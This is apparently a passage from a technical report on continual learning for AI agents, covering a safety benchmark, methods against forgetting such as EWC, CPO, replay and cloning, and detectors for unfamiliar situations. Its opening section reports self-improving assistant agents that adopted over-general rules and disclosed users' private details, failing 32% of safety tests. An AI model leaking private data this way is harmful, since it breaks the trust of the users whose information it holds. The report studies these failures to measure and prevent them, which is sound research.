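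The agents are personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to invented emails, calendars, bank records and health records. Their weights never change, but depending on the test, an agent can rewrite its operating instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools. It first works through ordinary tasks with feedback. Das and colleagues then switch off the updates and give it tasks that test its safety. In one example, feedback on an early task leads the agent to adopt a general rule that is useful there but later causes it to disclose access information the recipient doesn't need. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks each, and Das and colleagues ran it with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

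The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), and the paired copies failed none. But the copies' perfect record reflects how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tests that the copy had passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that the self-improving agent would fail and the copy would pass. They say the runs they found aren't necessarily representative.

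The results for every version of the tests, including those they discarded, show a much smaller difference:

| Outcome | Number of attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 | 17% |
| Only the self-improving agent failed | 514 | 15% |
| Only the copy failed | 242 | 7% |
| Neither failed | 2,088 | 61% |

Overall, the self-improving agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. In more than half of the self-improving agents' failures, the copy failed too. Das and colleagues report that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but their calculation treats the attempts as independent when many were rewordings of the same task. The search also targeted this kind of gap, so even 8 percentage points may be too high an estimate for ordinary use.

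These failures again suggest badly generalised habits more than new aims. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Others turned a rule that suited one task into a rule for all tasks. Greater ability may have contributed here too, because an agent that gets further with a task has more chances to reveal something it shouldn't. The self-improving agents completed 47% of the test tasks, and the copies completed 36%.

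Das and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an earlier update had caused each failure. They acknowledge that their paired comparisons can link a failure only to self-improvement as a whole. Tracing it to one update would require a copy of the agent that differs only in that update. Such a copy is fairly easy to make when an agent stores what it has learned in files, because someone can delete a single rule or tool and rerun the test. An agent like SEAgent stores what it has learned across billions of weights, so there is no separate file to delete for each lesson.

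## Which training methods preserve old behaviour?

Most methods for preventing forgetting penalise changes to the weights an old skill depends on, make the agent keep practising that skill, or store new skills in separate weights. The arm at the drawer is a hard case for all of them because it needs both an old skill and a new one for the same task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC lets every weight change, but penalises changes to the ones that matter most to an old skill.

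After training on the old task, the developers save the weights, $\theta^*$. They then run the trained policy on old situations and estimate how strongly each weight affects its choices:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a\mid s,\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This quantity is called the Fisher information. During later training, the program adds a penalty to the loss:

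$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects the old skill more strongly.

The two-weight robot, which forgot how to go right in an open corridor while learning to go left at a barrier, shows how this works. Its weights started at (3, 0), and the old situation had the input (1, 0). There the robot went right with probability 0.953, so

$$F_1 = 0.953\times 0.047^2 + 0.047\times 0.953^2 \approx 0.045$$

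The second input was zero in the old situation, so $F_2 = 0$. The penalty therefore pulls the first weight back towards 3 and leaves the second free to change. Only one pair of weights, (3, −5.93), gets the robot past the obstacle 95% of the time with no penalty, and it works for both skills.

Penalizing changes to both weights equally wouldn't help, because the pair closest to the starting point that meets the obstacle's target is (0.15, −3.80), and the robot forgets its old skill with those weights.

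The strength of the penalty also matters. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for going left at the obstacle and 0 for going right, and learns in very small steps. The table shows its weights when its probability of going left there first reaches 0.95.

| $\lambda$ | First weight | Second weight | Right in old situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | −3.80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.98 | −5.17 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.93 | −5.88 | 0.95 |

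With $\lambda = 1$, the old skill first drops to 0.81, then partly recovers because the updates at the obstacle get weaker as the robot masters it, while the penalty keeps pulling the first weight back. Protecting the first weight also slows new learning. If that weight couldn't move, the robot would need about 1.6 times as many updates to learn to go left.

EWC needs one pass over old data to calculate the Fisher values, and after that its penalty adds little computation to each update. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) adds the Fisher values from successive tasks together, so the program stores one old value and one Fisher value per weight, however many tasks there have been. At four bytes per number, these take up about 260 megabytes for the NetHack network of 33 million weights and 56 gigabytes for a robot model of 7 billion.

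In the original experiments, an agent with EWC learned many Atari games in sequence without catastrophic forgetting, but its total score was lower than that of ten separate agents each trained on one game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that the Fisher values may be too rough an estimate of how much each weight matters. The values do carry some information, since random changes to the weights of an agent playing *Breakout* harmed its play less when the changes were smaller for weights with high Fisher values than when they were the same size for all weights.

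### How EWC misjudges which weights matter

EWC gives the least protection to the skills an agent has learned best. For a choice between two actions, the Fisher value is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct action. This product is 0.045 for the robot, which is right about 95% of the time, but only 0.001 for a robot that is right 99.9% of the time.

A very confident policy can absorb a small change in its weights, so a low value makes sense for small changes. The trouble comes with large ones. Suppose each robot's log-odds of going right fall to 0.15, which leaves it only slightly better than chance:

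| Probability before | KL divergence | EWC penalty with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The second robot's behaviour has changed more, but its penalty is much smaller. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't correct this imbalance, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, say this is a main reason for EWC's poor results. They propose reversing the sign of the network's output scores when calculating a weight's importance. A confident correct choice then looks like a confident mistake, which produces a large gradient. The importance of the first weight becomes 0.91 for the first robot and nearly 1 for the second. Liu and Chang report that this version significantly outperforms ordinary EWC at image classification and at learning instructions about images.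 They didn't test it on reinforcement learning.

Memory Aware Synapses, a related method, measures how much each weight affects the size of the network's outputs. It avoids the problem with confident choices, but it can strongly protect weights that only make an already unlikely answer even less likely, which needlessly limits the network's ability to learn.

Part of the error comes from how people calculate the Fisher values. The formula averages over the actions the policy might choose, including its rare mistakes. Liu and Chang's version of EWC uses only the correct answers, which would give the robot a value of 0.002 instead of 0.045. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the most common calculation in this field is an even cruder approximation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) skips the calculation and uses the running record of squared gradients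 that many training programs already keep. Using this record worked slightly better than using the Fisher values in three supervised set-ups.

EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately, although a skill may depend on a combination of weights. Suppose the robot's sensors mixed the two inputs, so that the old situation was (0.71, 0.71) and the obstacle was (−0.14, 0.99). The overlap is still 0.6, and some pair of weight values still serves both skills. But both weights now have the same Fisher value, 0.023, so the penalty restricts them equally and favours the solution that loses the old skill. A full Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights, would avoid this, but for the NetHack network it would have about $10^{15}$ entries.

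### EWC in reinforcement learning

Nolle and colleagues added EWC to the PPO agent that learned four kinds of parking in turn. The agent forgot less, but it still got worse at earlier kinds of parking as it learned new ones. Changing EWC's settings didn't help significantly. They note that when studies test the same method on both supervised and reinforcement learning, it tends to prevent less forgetting in reinforcement learning.

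The parking agent used mostly the same weights for every kind of space, which may explain the result. If two tasks need different values of the same weight, a strong penalty on changing it prevents the agent from learning the new task, while a weak one allows the agent to lose the old skill.

Wołczyk and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in all three of their environments, and in each it did worse than the best other method. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the agent's success in Room 7 stable and sped up learning, but the agent's score levelled off below that of plain fine-tuning. In the robot sequence, EWC clearly beat plain fine-tuning. In NetHack, it helped for a while on the fourth level, but then the agent's performance deteriorated.

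### Continual Policy Optimization

EWC's extra gradient calculations are inconvenient for models with billions of weights. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues published a method called Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which instead estimates a weight's importance from how far it moved while the model was learning the old task.

Their argument starts from their finding that the KL divergence on old tasks limits how much a model can forget. Close to the old weights, this divergence is approximately

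$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_{kk}\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the weights at the end of the old task. This has the same form as EWC's penalty. A policy-gradient update moves each weight by an amount that depends on the same gradients as the Fisher value, so weights with high Fisher values should tend to move further. Under simplifying assumptions, Luo and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{movement of weight } k)^2\bigr] = \eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_k\,F_{kk}$$

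Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma_A^2$ measures the size of the reward signal. $C_k$ depends on noise and on how consistently the rewards push weight $k$ in one direction. If $C_k$ is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement gives the same order as ranking them by Fisher value. If $C_k$ varies a lot, the method may protect the wrong weights, although Luo and colleagues show that it's enough for $C_k$ to be large for many of the important ones.

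CPO works as follows:

1. It trains the model on the first task with no protection.
2. It compares the weights before and after that task, and marks the fraction $p$ that moved most within each weight matrix.
3. On the next task, it adds a penalty for moving the marked weights.
4. After that task, it marks more weights in the same way and keeps the old marks.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{marked}}\lvert\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k\rvert$$

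where $n$ is the number of marked weights. This penalty grows in proportion to the distance moved, while EWC's grows with the square. The difference matters near the starting point. EWC's pull is zero at first, so a weight always gives way a little. CPO's pull has full strength from the first step.

Suppose the two-weight robot started with weights of (0, 0) when it learned its old skill. Only the first weight moved, so CPO would mark that one. Updates at the obstacle push it with a strength of at most 0.15, so any $\lambda$ above 0.15 holds it at 3, and only the second weight changes.

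Luo and colleagues tested CPO on MRCL, their series of five tasks combining images and text, with a model of 4 billion weights.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO without protection | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO with randomly chosen weights | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| CPO with a squared penalty | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

CPO learned almost as much as GSPO, the strongest unprotected method, but lost about 3 points on the first four tasks, compared with 18 for GSPO. Protecting randomly chosen weights hardly helped, so the movement ranking does find weights that matter. The squared penalty did nearly as badly as random protection, which Luo and colleagues attribute to many small changes adding up. CPO also had the highest final accuracy with models of 2 and 8 billion weights.

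The 4-billion-weight model also kept most of its earlier abilities. On eleven other measures of visual reasoning, it averaged 64.3% after CPO, up from 59.5% before any of this training. That average includes one large loss, from 68% to 49%, on questions about photographs of real-world scenes.

CPO protects nothing during the first task, because it has no record yet of which weights moved. This matters for an arm facing its first obstacle after release. To protect the arm's grip, developers would need a copy of the weights from before the arm learned to grip. CPO can also miss a weight that barely moved in training because it was already right. The number of protected weights grows with each task, which leaves less of the network free to learn. If CPO marked a new 10% each time, half the weights would be protected after five tasks.

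Luo and colleagues tested CPO on models that answer questions, and their main comparison doesn't include EWC or replay. Whether CPO would help a robot that learns by trial and error is unknown.

### Replaying old experience

An agent can also keep an old skill by continuing to practise it. In its simplest form, this means training on a mixture of stored and new experience:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

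where $\rho$ is the share of old experience. The method needs no estimate of which weights matter. If an update at the obstacle damages the old skill, the error on old experience rises and later updates correct it.

In the robot sequence, Wołczyk and colleagues kept examples from the arm's earlier training in SAC's replay buffer while the arm learned new tasks. This worked better than EWC. They didn't use this method in the two games because the agents there were trained with PPO, which has no replay buffer.

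Zuffer and colleagues point out that storage grows with the number of tasks, and that old data can raise privacy problems, for example in healthcare. Stored rewards can also be out of date. If the operator has changed the goal, replay keeps training the agent on the old one, as happened with the pendulum that learned to hold a position between its two targets.

### Cloning the base policy

Behavioural cloning preserves the old policy's choices and doesn't need any rewards. Before fine-tuning, the developers collect a set of states $\mathcal{B}$ from the old task and record the action probabilities of the base policy $\pi_0$ in each one. During fine-tuning, they add the loss

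$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{B}}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\parallel\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]$$

CPO tries to limit old-task divergence indirectly, but someone who has kept the old states can measure it and train the agent to reduce it.

For the two-weight robot, updates at the obstacle reduce the log-odds of going right in the old situation at a rate of at most 0.15. Cloning, given the same importance as the reward, raises them at a rate of $0.95-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of going right there. At the maximum rate of loss, the two balance at $p = 0.80$, so $p$ can't fall below that. It then climbs back towards 0.95 as the robot masters the obstacle. The same holds for the mixed-up sensors where EWC failed, because cloning acts on the robot's choices, however the weights produce them.

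Cloning worked best in the robot sequence. The arm completed all four jobs in a row 80% of the time. If the jobs were equally hard and independent, that would require about 95% success at each.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, cloning kept the agent's success rate in Room 7 close to the base policy's. For the first 20 million steps, the agent did about as well as one trained with plain fine-tuning. It began to do better at about the time it started reaching Room 7, where it still had a skill that the other agent had to relearn.

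Wołczyk and colleagues judged each method by how well the agent performed its new task. They found that old skills survived where the new task needed them, but they didn't check whether the agents kept skills that the new task never used. They also protected only the policy network, not the critic, so cloning would have to counteract any errors in the critic's estimates.

Cloning can also take place after the new task is finished. In *DisCoRL* (Traoré, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2019), a small wheeled robot learned to reach a target, circle a target and escape from another robot. It learned each task with a separate policy that was free to change. After each task, the researchers recorded about 10,000 of the policy's observations and the corresponding action probabilities, then deleted the policy. Finally, they used the recordings to train one new network to imitate all three policies.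 Training a network to imitate a policy is called distillation.

Distilling a policy took a few minutes, while learning one by trial and error took several hours. The final network could do all three tasks in simulation and on a physical robot. No one had to specify the task, because the targets had different colours. Traoré and colleagues had also tried several methods that penalise change, but these failed.

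The recordings consisted of colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten thousand of these take up about 1.5 gigabytes uncompressed, so storage could become a burden after hundreds of tasks. Another drawback of learning each task separately is that an arm would have to learn to grip cylinders again for the drawer task, even though it could still pick them up from the table.

### Kickstarting

Kickstarting also trains the agent to imitate its base policy, but only in the states it visits now:

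$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\parallel\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]$$

This method differs from cloning only in where the states come from. It needs no old data, but developers have to keep the base policy and run it on each new state.

In NetHack, kickstarting worked best, raising the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, and cloning came second. The base policy was an imperfect copy of a good player, so it already behaved fairly well on the first level, where the agent spent its early training. Imitating it there did little harm and stopped the agent's behaviour from deteriorating. As the agent got deeper into the dungeon, the imitation loss began to protect its behaviour there too.

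Kickstarting was less effective on the Sokoban puzzle. The agent didn't reach the puzzle early in training, so it got no training on pushing boxes during that time. Cloning preserved the skill better because it used the expert's games, which provided examples of Sokoban from the start of training.

Kickstarting fails completely when there is a state coverage gap. An arm at a shut drawer would learn to imitate a base policy that cannot open drawers. It would also get no practice with cylinders, because it never reaches one. The two-weight robot shows both problems. At the obstacle, the base policy wrongly goes right 86% of the time. If kickstarting and the reward are weighted equally, learning stops when the robot goes left only 38% of the time. By then, its probability of going right in the old situation has fallen to 90%, and kickstarting does not restore it.

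With a weaker penalty, the robot could get past the obstacle but would forget more of its old skill. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest trying both cloning and kickstarting when it's unclear which kind of gap an agent faces, but they leave combining the two to future work.

### Storing skills in separate weights

New training can't damage an old skill if it leaves the old weights unchanged. The simplest approach is to save a copy of the whole network after each task. Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, make more use of what the agent already knows. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes how they add a new network, called a column, for each task. Connections from the older columns let the new one reuse their features.

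Each new column needs connections from all the earlier ones, so the tenth task adds nine sets of connections and brings the total to 45. Running the network also takes longer with every task.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, propose CKA-RL, which keeps one network and stores each later task as a list of changes to its weights. They call this list a knowledge vector. For task $k$, the weights are

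$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j<k}\alpha_j v_j + v_k$$

The base weights come from the first task and never change. The agent learns the new vector $v_k$ and the shares $\alpha_j$, which add up to 1 and set how much it borrows from each earlier task. The base weights and the scaled vectors are summed into a single set of weights, so the network runs at the same speed however many tasks it has learned.

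To save memory, CKA-RL keeps only a limited number of vectors, five in the two Atari games. When there are too many, it replaces the two most similar ones with their average. This makes both old policies less exact. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $S$, the average lies at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2-2S}$$

from each. For a similarity of 0.9, that is 22% of a vector's length.

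The researchers tested CKA-RL on sequences of robot-arm tasks and variations of the Atari games *Freeway* and *Space Invaders*, with ten runs each. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three sequences.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One network, fine-tuned on each task in turn | 0.21 |
| The same, with a copy saved after each task | 0.70 |
| CompoNet, another method with a module per task | 0.72 |
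| CKA-RL | 0.75 |

Saving copies accounts for most of the improvement. CKA-RL adds a little to the score and needs less memory. On the robot-arm tasks, it scored 0.46 against 0.44 for the next best method, an especially small lead compared with the variation in the scores.

These scores assume that someone knows which weights to use, because the stored vectors protect an old skill only if the agent switches back to them. When the researchers ran only the final policy on every task, CKA-RL averaged 0.40, almost the same as the next best method. In *Freeway*, its score on an earlier task fell by an average of 0.45 after it learned a new one.

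Smaller add-on modules need fewer extra parameters than separate weights for each task. MaskNet freezes a network and learns a mask for each task, which adjusts how strongly each fixed weight counts. In *Freeway*, MaskNet's scores on earlier tasks fell by only 0.04, but its average score was just 0.06, so it had learned little that it could forget. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, also lost 0.04 but averaged 0.28. In *Space Invaders*, MaskNet scored zero.

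A low-rank correction (LoRA) is another kind of add-on. *Simple Recipe Works* trained a single correction of about 100 million numbers on all its tasks in turn, for a robot model with 7 billion weights. A separate correction for each task would add about 1.4% to the model's size per task, and switching it off would restore the base policy exactly, but the experiment doesn't show how well separate corrections would work.

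An agent that isn't told which task it faces has to work it out, and OWL was much less successful in the grid worlds when it had to do this.

Keeping separate weights also doesn't solve the problem when the cylinder is in a drawer. If the arm trains a copy of its network to open the drawer, the original still works at an open table. But the copy will forget how to grip while it learns to pull, and will then fumble with the cylinder inside. The arm could switch back to the original once the drawer is open, but only if it has a signal for when to switch and the original can handle a cylinder in a drawer.

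### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it stores | Extra computing | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and their importance | One pass over old data, then little | Very confident skills, or skills that depend on combinations of weights |
| CPO | Previous weights and a mark on the protected ones | Very little | During the first new task |
| Replay | Old experience with rewards | More examples per update | Old data is private or out of date |
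| Cloning | Old states with action probabilities | More examples per update | Nobody has kept suitable old states |
| Kickstarting | The base policy | Running the base policy on new states | The base policy can't handle the obstacle |
| Separate weights | One set per task, unless merged | Little, except for progressive networks | The agent uses the wrong set, or needs two skills in one job |

Only Wołczyk and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same tasks. Cloning came first or second in all three of their environments, which makes it the safest choice when old states are available. For the arm, that could mean recording a few thousand moments of picking up cylinders before training on the drawer begins. If old data can't be used during fine-tuning, they recommend EWC or kickstarting. Only EWC would suit the drawer, since kickstarting would teach the arm to keep failing. They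 also note that EWC needs the least computing of the methods they tried.

These experiments didn't include the much larger models that many newer robots use. For those models, the best evidence is that rehearsal has worked in imitation learning.

### Preserving bad habits

All these methods preserve the base policy. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that this can do harm if the policy isn't worth keeping, because it stops the agent from improving. Suppose someone rebuilds the corridor so that the two-weight robot should now go left in its old situation too. If cloning counted as much as the reward, the robot would still go right 78% of the time when it stopped improving. If cloning counted a tenth as much, the robot would go right only 9% of the time, but its good habits would also be less protected.

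Cloning can also preserve an agent's goals. It would help a CoinRun agent keep running to the end of the level as well as it would help the agent keep dodging obstacles. If a robot arm handles glass too roughly, training it on its recorded behaviour will teach it to keep doing so.

With cloning, developers can leave states where they want the behaviour to change out of the training data. They could do something similar with EWC by calculating the Fisher values only on states where the old behaviour is good, but EWC would still protect any weight that supports both good and bad habits. Kickstarting gives them less choice, because the agent's current behaviour determines which states the method covers.

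Choosing the states requires someone to know which behaviour is good. For the arm, that's fairly easy, because it should keep its grip and change what it does at the drawer. In NetHack it's harder, because only someone who knows the whole game would see why the agent should keep its skill at Sokoban. Wołczyk and colleagues call it an open problem to tell which behaviours to keep and which to forget.

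## How can an unfamiliar situation be detected?

Developers can record a robot arm's old behaviour before it trains on a drawer only if they know the drawer is there. When nobody is watching, they need a detector, a program that runs alongside the policy and gives each time step an anomaly score. The score should be higher in situations that training didn't cover, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. WorldCloner's rule checks detected unfamiliar situations in simple grid worlds, but noisier environments need statistical methods.

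### Why one observation isn't enough

Much of the research on detecting unfamiliar inputs concerns image classifiers, which receive one image at a time, so the detector only has to judge whether each image resembles the training images. Suppose a robot arm trained to open drawers pulls on one that is held shut by a hidden latch. Each camera image shows a gripper on the handle of a shut drawer, as the training images did at the start of every successful pull. The situation is abnormal because the drawer is still shut after the arm has pulled for a second, which no single image can show.

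A slow sensor causes similar trouble. If readings arrive half a second late, each one looks normal but doesn't match the arm's latest action. The agent's actions also determine what it observes next, so a fault can lead it into stranger and stranger situations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore argues for testing detectors on whole sequences of states and actions.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that waiting for reward to fall may reveal a change too late in a high-stakes setting. A robot arm that earns a reward only at the end of a job could do damage well before its average reward falls, and the fall wouldn't show what had changed.

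### What a detector can measure

One option is the distance between the current readings and the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how readings normally vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ holds the latest readings, $\mu$ their training averages and $\Sigma$ their covariances. Suppose an arm's motor current and grip force are correlated at 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $z$ is 4.2. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other two below, $z$ is 80, although neither reading is more extreme than before. This distance detects a faulty sensor well, but it can miss the hidden latch, because the readings may all be ordinary.

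A learned model of the environment's dynamics can catch the latch. PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network $m$ gives a range of possible outcomes, from which the program draws samples $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}$. The score is the squared distance from the real outcome to the nearest sample:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

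If the sampled outcomes of a pull leave the drawer 9, 10 and 11 cm open, and it actually opens 10.2 cm, the score is 0.04, the squared distance to the nearest sample. If the drawer stays shut, the score is 81. Using the nearest sample avoids false alarms when several outcomes are normal.

Disagreement between such networks is a different signal. Networks trained on different samples of the same data tend to agree where they had plenty of examples and disagree where they had few. But the disagreement score compares their predictions only with each other, not with what happens next. At the latched drawer, every network predicts that the drawer will open, so the score stays low. It rises only if the latch eventually leads the arm into a situation that looks unfamiliar.

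A detector can also summarise the last few time steps. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, calculates 794 statistics for each sensor over a short window, such as the average, the largest value and how strongly each reading depends on the one before. It scores them with isolation forests, which split the training data at random until each point is alone. A point that takes few splits to separate is unusual.

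All these scores need a threshold, and choosing one involves guessing how large an unforeseen change will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by comparing a world model with itself. The model estimates the current situation from its history and the latest image together. The program then measures the KL divergence between this full estimate and three poorer ones, based on the history alone, the image alone and neither. It raises an alarm when

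$$D_{\text{history}} > D_{\text{neither}} - D_{\text{image}}$$

In a familiar situation, the history predicts the image well, so $D_{\text{history}}$ is small. With illustrative values of 0.5 for history, 1.5 for the image and 6 for neither, there is no alarm, because 0.5 is less than 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. If a change raises $D_{\text{history}}$ to 5 and $D_{\text{image}}$ to 3, the alarm goes off, because 5 is greater than 6 − 3 = 3. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule with frozen policies in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, and report that it did better than existing detectors. The rule needs a well-trained world model. Early in training, it flagged everything as new.

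### DEEDEE's two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. The paper's summary describes these as the mean of an episode and a similarity to a summary of the training data. The algorithm itself uses a moving window of ten steps and calculates, for each sensor:

- the mean of the ten readings
- the similarity between the latest reading $x_{10}$ and the other nine, given by

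$$k = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

The constant $s$ is 1.5, and the developers tune $\sigma$ on a separate set of 100 episodes. Each sensor has its own isolation forest, trained on the pairs of statistics from the training windows. While the agent runs, each forest scores the latest pair, and the anomaly score is the average of these scores over all sensors.

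Suppose an arm normally pulls with a force that wavers by 0.1 newtons around 5, then has to pull with 6. With $\sigma = 1$, the two statistics change as follows:

| Window | Mean | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten readings around 5 N | 5.0 | 1.37 |
| First reading of 6 N | 5.1 | 0.0002 |
| Ten readings around 6 N | 6.0 | 1.37 |

The similarity reacts to the jump, then returns to normal. By that time the mean has settled at the new level.

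Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on a cart that balances a pole and on two simulated arms, Reacher and Pusher. Many earlier tests added fresh random noise at every step, but Nasvytis and colleagues had argued that real faults tend to persist from one moment to the next. Two of the three sets of tests therefore used noise correlated over time. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal time step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table averages the published results within each set.

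| Change | Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the readings | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Altered actions, body mass or forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Aljaafari and colleagues report an average gain of about 5 points, which matches the first row. Over all 44 tests, DEEDEE's lead over DEXTER is 2.6 points. PEDM was much better than DEEDEE at detecting some large changes, averaging 0.89 to DEEDEE's 0.68 on the five severe alterations to Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues had found a similar pattern with DEXTER, which generally beat PEDM on minor changes and lost to it on severe ones.

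The saving in computation is clearer. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. It therefore trains roughly 550 times as fast as DEXTER, close to the reported figure of 600.

DEEDEE's simplicity has drawbacks. It treats each sensor separately and ignores the agent's actions, so it has no direct way to tell that a pull should have moved the drawer. Averaging the scores across sensors can also hide a local fault. If the score for one of 45 sensors rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the overall score rises by only 0.011.

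### Eight detectors and a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, tests detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy until it landed reliably, then froze it. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights with each of nine faults. Every fault began a third of the way through the flight, which left 334 steps to detect it.

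The table shows the best detector for seven of the faults. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm, counting 334 steps whenever it raised none.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of training data | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | Density of training data | 0.919 | 45 |
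| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements grow larger gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, at 0.874, followed by window statistics at 0.839. The detectors performed worst on late readings and on the fault tied to the main engine, both of which leave many observations looking normal. PEDM never raised an alarm for the main-engine fault, even though its scores on those flights were somewhat higher than on normal ones.

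A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, since it measures only how well the scores separate normal data from faults. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score it gave on a held-out set of normal data, so few faults exceeded it. Detection also depends on the size of the fault. When the fault made every movement larger, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.61 for the mildest version to 0.93 for the most severe.

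Detecting a fault doesn't identify its cause either. When an engine command stuck, the flight log still recorded the command the policy had given, so no detector had access to the mismatch between that command and what the engine did. The density method still detected the fault well because the stuck engine soon pushed the spacecraft into unusual states.

### When a detector finds faults that aren't there

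Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a new signal and then found no benefit from it. A large prediction error can mean that something has changed or just that the next state is hard to predict. Their detector, ACTI, therefore trains a forward model $q_f$, which predicts the next state, and a backward model $q_r$, which works out the previous one. It compares the two:

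$$i_t = \ln q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \ln q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

If a step is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over 20 steps.

Across six environments with ten policies each, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version that uses only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was not significantly different from ACTI's, it raised alarms about two steps sooner, and it did slightly better on another measure of accuracy.

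The gains came from less novel parts of the method. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and calibrating each time step separately raised it by 0.009. Taking the action into account added 0.010 across all severity levels. PEDM scores each step on its own, so averaging its scores in the same way might remove much of ACTI's lead.

Mittag and colleagues also controlled for scores that rise during a normal episode. A lander's movements may be harder to predict near the ground, for example, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 1 to 3 on every flight, with or without a fault. Comparing scores before and after the fault in the same flight would give a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the detector can't detect faults. The researchers instead ran a second flight from the same random seed without the fault and compared the two flights'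 scores at the same time steps, which would give this detector an AUROC of 0.5.

To see how much this mattered, they labelled the later part of normal episodes as faulty. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. In OOD-RL-Bench, the score of a detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the comparison was fair, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. An early trial with a single policy had put the benefit of using actions at 0.09, nine times the final estimate.

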